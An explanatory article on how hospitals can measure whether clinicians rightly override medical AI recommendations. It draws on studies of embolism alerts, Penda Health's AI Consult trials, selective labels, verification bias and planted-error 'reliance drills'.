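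But the 95th percentile can be a different radiologist every year. The 187 radiologists who read scans after the rollout were active for only 1.7 years on average, so most can't have been there throughout. If sceptical radiologists left and more trusting ones replaced them, the average rejection rate would fall even if nobody changed their habits.

The later rise could also be due to chance. The data end in August 2024, so the fifth year can cover only part of a year. If every radiologist had the same fixed 13% chance of rejecting an alert and saw 13 alerts, about what the average reading volume implies for a full year, the 95th percentile of rejection rates would be 31%. With only four alerts each in a shorter period, it would be 50%, and the median would be zero. The 31% and 50% figures are close to the study's 95th percentiles for years two and five. Real reading volumes vary much more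 than this, but the example shows that rejection rates in the most sceptical group could appear to rebound without anyone becoming more sceptical.

To find out whether individuals changed, the researchers would need to follow the same radiologists from year to year, which would be practical only for the busiest. The 42 radiologists with the most scans read 77% of the total, and a typical one saw about 105 alerts over the whole period. The 44 with the fewest scans read only 300 between them, so a typical one saw at most one or two alerts.

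Experience and reading volume had no clear relationship with rejection. Women rejected 11.6% of alerts and men 18.0%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). Since the researchers compared several characteristics, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The cursor data suggest that the same override rate can come from opposite habits. The quarter of radiologists who hovered over the fewest alerts (8%) rejected 19% of all alerts, and so did the quarter who hovered over the most (45%). A group in between, which hovered over 26% of alerts, rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who hovered least bypassed the alerts and relied on their own reading, while those who hovered most examined the AI's evidence closely and found reasons to reject it. If so, a hospital that knew only the 19% override rate would not know whether to encourage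 these radiologists to look at the alerts more.

### Follow-up scans

To see how disagreements turned out, the researchers looked for patients who had a second scan within 30 days. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) returned. The caption of the chart showing these results gives larger totals, apparently because they include patients from before the rollout.

Radiologists had disagreed with the AI's result for very few of the patients who returned. The published percentages imply that radiologists had rejected the alerts for 26 patients and that only the radiologist had found a clot in 48.

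| First scan | Returning patients | Second scan: both find no clot | Second scan: both find a clot | Second scan: only the radiologist finds a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist rejected the AI's alert | 26 | 65.4% | 30.8% | 3.8% |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 48 | 54.2% | 14.6% | 31.2% |

In eight of the 26 patients with rejected alerts (31%), the AI and the radiologist both found a clot on the second scan. Radiologists may have missed some of these clots on the first scan, but new clots could also have formed between scans. With so few patients, the margin of error runs from about 17% to 50%. More than nine in ten patients whose first scan produced a disagreement did not return. Those who did were probably more likely to be unwell, so missed clots may be more common among them.

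The second row is no easier to interpret, because treatment can clear a clot within weeks. A clot's absence from the second scan therefore doesn't prove that the radiologist's first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right. More than half of the clots that only the radiologist had found were absent from the second scan. But even when the AI and the radiologist had both found a clot at first, they both found one again in only 36.1% of returning patients.

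Even if the second scans were always right, 26 rejected alerts over the whole period would be far too few to show whether rejections became more or less accurate. Mortality doesn't show this either. The share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, too large a change to be chance, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged. But the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and radiologists diagnosed embolism in only about 12% of patients, so most deaths probably had little to do with how anyone responded to the AI.

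### Learning, automation bias or incentives

If the radiologists' habits did change, learning and automation bias are two possible explanations. The researchers add a third, that the institution gave radiologists reasons to agree with the AI, possibly including the fear of liability described earlier.

All three explanations predict fewer rejections, but they have different consequences for patients. Suppose that radiologists reject 30 of every 100 alerts at first and 12 later. If 12 of the 100 are false, radiologists could have started by rejecting 18 alerts for real clots as well, then learned to reject only the false alarms. If 30 are false, they could have started by rejecting every false alarm and later accepted 18 of them, and those 18 patients might now take blood thinners they don't need. Researchers could tell these cases apart only by checking a sample of both accepted and rejected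 alerts against a reference standard.

If radiologists were learning, they needed feedback, and second scans alone can't have provided it. At the average reading volume, a radiologist who rejected 30% of alerts would reject about four a year. If 5% of those patients returned for another scan, she would see about one such case every five years. She could have learned in other ways, such as looking again at a flagged region and finding the clot, or hearing from the patient's doctor.

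The automation bias explanation has a different weakness. If radiologists had generally become less careful, they should also have found fewer of the clots that the AI missed, but the overall rate at which they disagreed with negative results stayed at 2–3%. This is only weak evidence against a general decline in vigilance, because the rates for the median radiologist and the 75th percentile did fall. Radiologists could also have become biased towards the alerts alone, since an orange alert with a heat map may encourage deference that a grey marker does not.

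Incentives are the hardest to detect in these data, because they can change what radiologists report without changing what they believe. The wording of reports might give some indication. If radiologists increasingly accepted alerts by writing phrases such as "possible embolism", that would fit defensive practice better than growing confidence in the AI.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

A study of a system in Kenya shows how a comparison group can rule out some of these explanations. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care company. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees helped conduct it. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship.

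The system, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit, whenever she finishes an important field such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician may ignore. For a serious concern, it shows a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then leave her decision or change it, in which case the system checks again.

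Penda randomly chose about half of the clinicians at each clinic to receive the alerts. For the rest, the system ran in "shadow mode", checking the notes and recording its results but displaying nothing. The study ran for 11 weeks, from 30 January to 18 April 2025, and included 57 clinicians with alerts and 49 without.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any category was red. The researchers also tracked how often the first check was red.

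| | With alerts, at the start | With alerts, at the end | Shadow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in which a first check was red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Visits left in red | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% at the start, then about 40% |

This fall is much easier to interpret than the one in the embolism study because there is a shadow group for comparison. Penda adjusted the system's instructions during the first month to reduce unnecessary alerts, and the mix of illnesses may also have changed, but both changes should have affected the two groups about equally. The rate fell only among clinicians who saw the alerts, so the change must have come from how they responded to the alerts or how the alerts reached them.

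The hospital system in the embolism study could build a rough equivalent. It has 54,150 scans from before the rollout, which radiologists read without the AI. Running the current version of the platform on those scans would show how often their readings differed from the AI's when it could not have influenced them. Running the same version on scans from every year would show how much of the change came from updates to the AI.

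The fall at Penda came after it sped up the alert system and worked with clinicians, so it wasn't spontaneous drift. In the first month, clinicians with alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those without. Penda found that many alerts arrived too late because the system was slow, so it cut the average response time to under three seconds. It then appointed experienced colleagues as "champions", coached clinicians individually, and told each of them how their left-in-red rate ranked against their peers'. The researchers can't say how much each change contributed to the fall.

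The left-in-red rate counts all visits, not just those with a red alert, so it isn't strictly an override rate. It can fall because clinicians act on more of their alerts or because they trigger fewer. At the start, the left-in-red rate was about 83% of the first-check rate. If that proportion had stayed the same, the drop in red first checks from 45% to 35% would have lowered the left-in-red rate to about 29%. This accounts for roughly half of the fall to 20%. Clinicians also became more willing to resolve alerts, which accounts for the rest. The split is approximate, since a visit can start without a red result and end with one.

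Korom and colleagues take the fall in red first checks as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. Adding a missing detail to the notes could clear some alerts without affecting the patient's treatment, and Penda gave clinicians a reason to do this by ranking them on the result.

There is some evidence that care also improved. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had seen alerts, reviewed the notes from a random sample of visits. In the main period, after the coaching began, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with alerts. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. Higher reliance therefore coincided with fewer errors, as far as physicians could judge from the notes. Pairs of physicians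 who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappas between 0.22 and 0.29).

The physicians' ratings also show that red alerts were more useful for diagnosis and treatment than for tests. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, compared with 21% of those where it was left in green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%, but for tests they were 29% and 31%. A clinician who ignored red alerts about tests may not have been under-relying on the AI, because the colour gave little or no information about whether there was an error. A single left-in-red rate for all types of alert doesn't show this difference.

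As in the embolism study, the average did not show how divided the clinicians were. Among clinicians with alerts, the 10th percentile of the left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero. The 90th percentile worsened again towards the end, and the researchers suggest that these clinicians had generally disengaged from the system.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of AI Consult, with no new incentives to follow it. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the system from April to July 2025. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision justified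 in only 28.4% of cases.

These figures suggest widespread under-reliance. The panel judged 716 decisions unjustified, and at most 82 of these involved advice it had not rated safe and appropriate, so at least 634 unjustified decisions were about good advice. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of all 1,000 cases, so in at least 439 cases they did not fully follow good advice and the panel judged their decision unjustified. The override rate is 23% if partly following advice doesn't count as an override and 81% if it does.

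However, the trial did not show that following the alerts more would have helped patients recover. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the system and in 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues note that variable use of the system may have weakened its effect, and that the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

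The trial's adherence figures cover the whole period, so they don't show whether clinicians' habits changed. We also can't compare them directly with the 20% left-in-red rate from the earlier study, which counts visits instead of alerts. If Penda had tracked that rate the same way through both studies, it could have shown whether clinicians kept resolving alerts after the extra coaching and ranking ended, and so whether any change in reliance lasted.

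### Overrides without clinicians

A third paper, *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025), involved no actual overrides by clinicians, although it appears to report the largest fall in overrides of all. It reports that a new scoring system cut "clinician override rates" from 87.64% to 33.29% across 6,689 cases of cardiovascular disease.

The cases came from the records of a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The researchers gave the records to a modern language model, Qwen 2.5, which produced a diagnosis for each patient. The doctors who had treated these patients years earlier could not have seen its output. A formula then decided whether to count each AI diagnosis as overridden:

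> score = (weight 1 × AI's confidence) + (weight 2 × similarity to the recorded diagnosis) + (weight 3 × length score)

A case counted as an override if the score fell below a threshold. The AI rated its own confidence and how clearly it had explained its reasoning, and the clarity rating determined the weights and the threshold. The length score was 1 for diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 for all others.

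The formula can accept a diagnosis that a doctor would probably reject. For cases that the AI rated as highly transparent, the weights were 0.5 for the AI's confidence, 0.3 for similarity to the recorded diagnosis and 0.2 for length, and the threshold was 0.55. Suppose the confidence counts as 0.9, the similarity is only 0.1, the minimum allowed, and the diagnosis is of the favoured length. The score is 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.68, which is above the threshold even though the diagnosis hardly resembles the one in the patient's record.

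The fall from 87.64% to 33.29% came from adjusting the scoring system. Yu and colleagues tried different settings to reduce unnecessary overrides while giving extra weight to the risk of accepting a wrong diagnosis. Lowering a threshold makes the formula accept more cases without changing anyone's trust or behaviour.

The paper's other main result is largely circular. The AI's confidence was part of the formula, with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so a strong relationship between confidence and overrides was almost inevitable. The formula overrode 99.3% of diagnoses in which the AI had low confidence and 1.7% of those in which it had high confidence. The researchers interpret this as support for the idea that well-calibrated confidence scores increase clinicians' trust.

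The formula also couldn't work in this form during a real consultation, because it compares the AI's diagnosis with one a physician has already recorded. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare the formula's overrides with those of physicians in real time.

Researchers also calculated the embolism overrides afterwards, by comparing the AI's results with signed reports, but those radiologists could see the AI's alerts as they worked. A disagreement rate can be misleading when clinicians can't see the AI's output. Clinicians in Penda's shadow group left about 40% of visits in red, which would look like widespread rejection of the AI's advice, although they had never seen any of it.

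## Judging whether an override was right

A hospital's records can show that a clinician overrode an AI, but often not which of them was right. Waiting to see what happens to the patient often doesn't resolve this, because the clinician's decision affects what happens next. If a radiologist dismisses an embolism alert, the patient may go home without further tests, and nobody learns whether there was a clot. If an AI warns that a patient is about to have a heart attack and a doctor opens the blocked artery in time, the heart attack never happens, and the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

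### Missing and misleading outcomes

Records have *selective labels* when an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) gives an example from 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital. Only cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test, can settle whether a patient with chest pain has a new blockage in the arteries of the heart, so the hospital has definitive results only for patients whom doctors chose to test. If an algorithm rates an untested patient as high-risk, the record doesn't show whether the doctor missed a blockage or had a good reason not to test.

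Filling the gap with the algorithm's own predictions would be a mistake. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's algorithm did not use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that doctors often had. The researchers could obtain ECGs for some patients, and adding them lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of those patients, including all the highest-risk untested ones. The doctors had information suggesting that these patients were safer than the algorithm predicted.

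Selective labels can also make a misleading model look good. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three ECG models on catheterised patients to predict who would have a blocked artery opened or bypassed. Given one catheterised patient who had the procedure and one who didn't, the models scored the first higher 74–77% of the time. Among untested patients, they scored someone who had a major cardiac event in the next 30 days above someone who didn't only 38–48% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance.

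Their explanation is that some blockages don't show on an ECG. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with normal-looking ECGs have such a blockage. Doctors test 45 of the 50 because of their symptoms or blood tests, but only 95 of the other 950. Then 45 of the 140 tested patients (32%) have a blockage, compared with 5 of the 860 untested patients (0.6%). A model trained on the tested patients could learn that a normal-looking ECG predicts a blockage. The switch to a different outcome probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because models trained on conditions that do show on an ECG still scored 68–71%.

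A hospital that checked one of these models only against catheterisation results might conclude that doctors should override it less. Doctors would then follow the model more closely for the patients on whom it performs worst.

*Verification bias* is the error that selective checking introduces into estimates of accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* illustrates it with a study of an older lung scan for embolism. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography, the reference standard. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of embolism. A small clot that dissolved by itself could therefore count as a clot the scan missed if the patient had angiography, and as no clot if the patient did not. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

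### Reviewing accepted recommendations as well

Checking only the overrides is an extreme case of verification bias. Reviewers will find only AI errors that clinicians caught and correct recommendations that clinicians overrode, so the catch rate and the false override rate will both appear to be 100%. To estimate either rate, a hospital also has to review some accepted recommendations.

Suppose clinicians override 100 of 1,000 recommendations and accept 900. Reviewers check all 100 overrides and find that the AI was wrong in 60. They also check 90 randomly chosen acceptances and find that the AI was wrong in 4. Each sampled acceptance represents ten, so the 4 errors scale up to an estimated 40 among all 900.

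| | AI wrong | AI right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden (all reviewed) | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Accepted (estimated from 90 reviews) | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The estimated catch rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The estimated false override rate is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%.

If reviewers had checked only the overrides, as most appropriateness reviews of drug alerts do, they could have reported only that 60% of overrides were right. That percentage would stay the same if accepted errors rose from 40 to 140, even though the catch rate would fall from 60% to 30%.

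The estimate of the catch rate is very imprecise, however. With 4 errors in a sample of 90, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among acceptances runs from about 1.2% to 11%. That means 11 to 99 accepted errors, and a catch rate from 85% down to 38%. One more error in the sample would lower the estimated catch rate from 60% to 55%. The false override rate stays between 4.3% and 4.8% across the same interval, because nearly all the accepted recommendations are right throughout that range.

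Scaling up from checked cases to unchecked ones is an established correction for verification bias. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this correction, the Begg and Greenes method. In prostate cancer screening, for example, doctors usually recommend a biopsy only for men with a high level of prostate-specific antigen in their blood, so researchers know little about the false negatives, which are cancers in men with low levels. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found that corrections for this bias work poorly when there are few false negatives. Accepted AI errors pose the same problem, since a good AI makes few of them.

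Increasing the sample size narrows the estimate only slowly. If reviewers checked 300 acceptances and found 13 errors, the catch rate could still be anywhere from roughly 50% to 70%. They could instead sample more heavily from cases where errors are more likely, such as those where the AI reported low confidence, as long as they weight the results to match the full set of acceptances.

Reviewers also need to choose the sample, not just take the cases that happen to have a definitive test. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, an AI reading chest X-rays flagged possible fractures that radiologists had not reported. The researchers checked 11 of these cases, choosing ones that were clinically relevant and had a CT scan from the same visit. Doctors presumably order CT scans for the more worrying injuries, so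 the results may not apply to the other flags. The researchers call the check exploratory.

### What reviewers should see

Many studies save effort by reviewing only the cases where the AI and the clinician disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, pathologists in Wales reported on stomach biopsies without AI, and researchers then ran the AI on the same slides. The researchers took the diagnosis as correct if the two agreed, and at least two expert pathologists settled the case if they disagreed. This method could not detect errors that the AI and the original pathologist shared.

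This shortcut is easier to defend in the Welsh study than in ordinary use. The pathologists had not seen the AI's answer, so their agreement was independent evidence. When a clinician has seen the AI's answer, her agreement may just mean that she followed it. In the sampling example, the shortcut would count all 900 accepted recommendations as right and produce a catch rate of 100%.

A hospital also can't skip the review by assuming that either the clinician or the AI is usually right, because that depends on the AI, the task and the clinician. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* looked at 86 cases where at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and found that the radiologists were right in 76. But in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, consultants were right in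 45% of their disagreements with the AI, and junior residents in 33%.

Reviewers who know what the AI concluded may also defer to it. In the fracture study, agreement between radiologists about each examination rose from 0.52 without AI to 0.74 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise may have come from the AI helping them see real fractures, but they may also have copied its mistakes. Close agreement between reviewers who have seen the AI's answer is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

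In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, the expert reviewers knew the AI's output but still found four high-risk lesions it had missed, so they weren't simply approving its answers. The study can't show how many more they would have found without seeing the output, and its authors acknowledge the risk of bias.

The reviewer's employer can matter too. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, an AI searched for findings that radiologists at two hospitals had left out of their reports. A radiologist employed by the AI's vendor reviewed the discrepancies first, with the AI's findings and heat maps on screen. The hospitals' own radiologists then checked only the cases that this reviewer had judged to be important misses, so they could remove false alarms but not restore a real miss that the reviewer had rejected.

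Independent second reading is a safer design. In *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies*, two readers assessed each X-ray without seeing the AI's output or each other's answers, and a third settled any disagreement. This assumes that the readers seldom make the same mistake. If each misses 10% of fractures and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. But both will miss any fracture that doesn't show on the X-ray.

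The readers in that study also couldn't see the patient's history, earlier reports or other scans. This makes sense for testing an AI that sees only the X-ray, but it could be unfair to a clinician who overrode the AI because of something in the history. To judge an override, reviewers should see everything the clinician knew at the time except the AI's recommendation and the clinician's decision. They can then give their own answer, and the hospital can compare it with the AI's and the clinician's.

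Judging an override is harder when the only evidence is the clinician's own notes. The 108 physicians who rated Penda visits for Korom and colleagues worked only from the clinicians' records. If a clinician failed to ask about a symptom, her notes would not mention it, and a wrong diagnosis could look reasonable. AI Consult may also have prompted some clinicians to write fuller notes, which could have affected the ratings.

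### When reviewers disagree

Korom and colleagues trained their reviewers by video call, held regular sessions for questions and gave them agreed examples of every score. Two physicians rated 1,387 of the 5,666 visits in the sample, and their agreement was still low, as described earlier. Low agreement is less of a problem for comparing two groups than for estimating the catch rate. Reviewers' random mistakes affect clinicians with and without the AI about equally, so they mostly make the difference between the groups harder to detect, but they don't cancel out in a catch rate.

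Suppose that reviewers in the sampling example mistakenly judge 2% of the AI's right answers to be wrong. Most right answers are among the acceptances, so this adds about 17 false errors there and only one among the overrides. The estimated catch rate falls from 60% to about 52%, although the clinicians did nothing differently. In the 18-pathology study, the first two readers disagreed on 4.74% of cases, which is slightly more than the 4.4% of acceptances in which the AI was wrong in the example.

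Reviewers can also become stricter over the years, even if the written criteria stay the same. To detect this, a hospital could mix some old cases into each year's review and see whether reviewers still reach the same verdicts.

Some cases have no single right answer, even if a third expert is asked to choose one. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), an analysis of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, instead uses the average probability given by five expert radiologists as a graded reference standard. A hospital could use such averages to give overrides partial credit. If the experts put the probability of pneumonia at 70% and the AI reports none, an override counts as 0.7 of a catch and 0.3 of a false override.

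Partial credit works only if the experts' probabilities are accurate. An average of 50% is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that all five experts were unsure or that some were almost certain of pneumonia and others almost certain there was none. If the experts were split, the case might need a better test or a clearer definition of pneumonia.

Two different treatment choices can both be acceptable, perhaps because patients differ in what risks they will take. Reviewers could put such cases in a separate category and exclude them from both rates. The hospital should then report how many cases they excluded, since a change in that number could also change the rates.

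### Later tests and later harm

Later scans, biopsies and illnesses can provide evidence that doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. But doctors choose who gets a scan or biopsy, so the hospital has to assume that these patients resemble the rest and that their condition hasn't changed with treatment or time. Both assumptions were doubtful for the follow-up scans in the embolism study, where fewer than 4% of patients returned within 30 days.

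Statistical adjustment can only partly relax the first assumption. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a precise answer requires that the record contain everything relevant to who was tested, and that every type of patient had some chance of a test. If the decision-maker used unrecorded information, the data may give only a range of possible answers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose filling some of the gaps with the experts' decision where experts consistently agree. This would be risky for judging overrides, because any mistake the experts shared would count as correct.

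Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked instead at what happened to untested patients. Among those the algorithm rated as high-risk, the rate of major cardiac events over the next 30 days was well above the level at which clinical guidelines call for testing, and a third of the events led to death. Few of these patients should have become seriously ill if doctors had been right not to test them. The researchers doubt that doctors recognised the danger but considered the patients too frail for invasive treatment, partly because many did not even get an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

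This is good evidence that doctors missed blockages in the group as a whole. It can't show whether a doctor missed one in a particular patient, because a blockage may not lead to a cardiac event, and an event may have another cause.

### Comparing clinicians with similar patients

If a rota decides which clinician sees which patient, each clinician gets a similar mix of cases. Apart from chance, differences in patients' outcomes then reflect the clinicians' decisions. The most direct use of this idea to judge overrides comes from courts.

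*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city, who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations in 37,855 cases. The researchers counted a release as a failure if the defendant missed a court date or was arrested again. Detained defendants can do neither, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released.

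The study compares each judge's results with what would have happened if the court had released the same share of defendants strictly in order of their risk scores. Holding that share fixed separates accuracy from leniency, because a judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but prefers to detain more people will match its results.

Suppose a judge releases 83% of defendants, and 18% of those fail. The algorithm would have released the 83% with the lowest scores, but judges detained some of them, so we don't know whether those defendants would have failed. To estimate the failure rate for the whole low-score group, the researchers compare all the judges' release and failure rates within it. If judges who release 80% of the group see 13% fail, and judges who release 90% see 14.5% fail, extending the line to a 100% release rate gives a 16% failure rate. By this estimate, the judge's overrides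 raised the failure rate by two percentage points.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the failure rate by 2.4 points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so no one could have identified the better judges from their override rates. The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked more effectively, although the review *Man and machine* (2026) calls this evidence suggestive because there were so few judges.

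Without near-random assignment, the researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also had to assume that the line across judges continues to 100% and that every judge was trying to prevent the same kinds of failure.

Near-random assignment also occurs in medicine. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains that emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration assign X-rays to radiologists nearly at random at each place and time. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used this to compare how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. Differences in skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. That study did not involve AI advice, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use near-random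 assignment to study the embolism platform.

Extending the line to 100% is harder to justify in medicine. The judges released 83% of defendants, so the line needed only a short extension. Doctors send far fewer chest-pain patients for catheterisation, so researchers would have to guess what testing nearly everyone would show.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer avoid this problem by comparing shifts. Some shifts test more patients than others, and which shift treats a patient depends on when she arrives. Patients on high-testing shifts did no better on average, but among those the algorithm rated as high-risk, more testing led to 41.9% fewer heart attacks and arrhythmias and 34.7% fewer deaths over the next year. The algorithm therefore seems to have been right about many of the patients doctors left untested. However, the doctors never saw its predictions, so they weren't overriding it.

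Clinicians' aims also vary more than those of bail judges, who are legally required to consider only the risk of failure. A radiologist may report doubtful clots because she considers a missed clot much worse than an unnecessary course of blood thinners. A comparison that counts both mistakes equally could make her look less skilled when she only has different priorities.

Finally, the method needs many cases. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, and the estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to rely on. In the embolism study, the busiest quarter of radiologists typically read about 980 scans each with the platform in place, and the AI flagged only about one scan in ten. A large health system might be able to show that its radiologists' overrides help patients on the whole, but someone still has to review the case to find out whether a particular override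 was right.

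## Planted errors and tests without AI

A hospital can avoid much of that reviewing by deliberately inserting some wrong recommendations, called *planted errors*, to see whether clinicians catch them. Because the hospital knows the right answers in advance, it can count accepted errors, which it can't identify from logs, as easily as overridden ones.

The hospital can also plant errors more often than the AI makes them. In the earlier sampling example, reviewers checked 100 overrides and 300 acceptances to place the catch rate between roughly 50% and 70%. Planting 100 errors would give about the same precision with a quarter of the cases and no expert review. If clinicians caught 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from 50% to 69%.

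Planted errors measure only how often doctors catch the AI's mistakes. A doctor who rejected every recommendation would score 100%, so the hospital also needs cases where it knows the AI is right.

### The reliance drill

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations routinely test their staff with *reliance drills*, in which investigators discreetly add a mistake to an AI system's output and record whether the user rejects it. The paper reports no drills on real staff.

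Hunter and colleagues call a person over-reliant only if she follows AI advice on a problem that she would have solved better alone. This is narrower than accepting any wrong recommendation, because it leaves out errors she would have made anyway. Their drill has five steps:

1. Investigators choose the mistake. It can't be too obvious, but it must be bad enough that the user would have done better without the AI. If they can't say in advance how bad that is, they can use a range of mistakes from minor to glaring.
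2. They assess the risk. An unannounced drill during ordinary work gives a more accurate picture of how people behave, while a drill in a separate test environment is safer.
3. They run the drill. A user who reports the mistake passes, and the investigators stop a user who accepts it and flag her as potentially over-reliant.
4. They look for harm. They check that nobody has acted on the false advice, and watch for anxiety, low morale, and users who start to reject good advice or turn to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor.
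5. They correct over-reliance, starting with a warning. If that fails, they can move on to training, extra safeguards or, in extreme cases, removing the AI.

An AI can generate the planted errors. Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a language model, an exam question about a breathless woman with an unusual heart sound, and instructed it to mislead the user as convincingly as possible. It answered aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and gave a plausible explanation. The correct answer was a hole between the heart's upper chambers, and the model usually answered correctly without that instruction.

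In their healthcare example, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients' emails. In about one email in a thousand, the AI would deliberately include a small but medically important mistake. If the doctor tried to send that email, the system would block it and flag the doctor. Most of these emails aren't urgent, so a short delay should do little harm, and doctors could suspend the drills when they needed to reply immediately.

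At that rate, the drill would measure a group much better than an individual. A doctor who sends 40 drafts a day would face about nine drills a year. If she catches 80% of errors, she still has an 87% chance of failing at least one drill that year. A hospital with 100 such doctors would run about 900 drills, enough to estimate their average catch rate to within about three percentage points. A warning after one failure does little harm, but a hospital would need more evidence before sending a doctor on a course.

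Feedback also makes it harder to track reliance over time. Hunter and colleagues recommend telling doctors about their mistakes and debriefing them after each drill. This should make doctors more careful, so the catch rate might stay level in a hospital where it would have fallen without the drills. To measure the underlying drift, the hospital would have to delay feedback for a randomly chosen group of doctors and compare them with the rest.

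The paper also answers doubts about whether drills are worth the expense. It compares drills with phishing simulations, the fake scam emails that companies send their own employees, and proposes a trial with about 150 medical students. Each student would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour, either alone, with AI advice, or with AI advice that included one or two planted errors followed by feedback. If the students given planted errors did worse overall than those given ordinary AI advice, the drill might have made them too sceptical. The trial would test whether drills change behaviour, but not whether people who catch planted errors also catch real ones, which matters more if a hospital wants to use the results as a measurement.

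### Airport bags and mammography test sets

Airport security already uses planted threats. Software called *threat image projection* adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots a threat, she presses a button, and the system then shows her that the picture was artificial. If she doesn't press it, the system shows her what she missed. The employer can add up the results over months of ordinary work.

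The airport method is safer than Hunter and colleagues' drill because the weapon doesn't exist, so missing it endangers nobody. A planted error in a real patient's email or scan gives a doctor false advice about somebody who needs care. Radiology could copy the airport method by adding an old scan with a known clot to the queue under an invented name, with a grey marker wrongly indicating that the AI had found nothing. A radiologist who accepted the marker would harm no one, but the test would take up some of her reading time, and the hospital would have to keep the invented patient out of its real records.

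Mammography readers in the UK's breast screening programme regularly take tests under a scheme called PERFORMS. They read sets of difficult mammograms whose true results the organisers already know, and see how they compare with other readers. Every reader can judge the same cases, which makes comparisons fairer than in daily practice. But they know they are being tested, and the sets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so readers have good reason to look harder than usual.

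The two schemes test whether screeners can find weapons and whether readers can find cancers. Neither was designed to measure reliance on AI. To measure that, the organisers would have to show an AI recommendation with each image and make some of the recommendations wrong.

### What clinicians catch

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 40 mammograms. Each mammogram came with an AI suggestion for its BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82.3% and 45.5% of the time.

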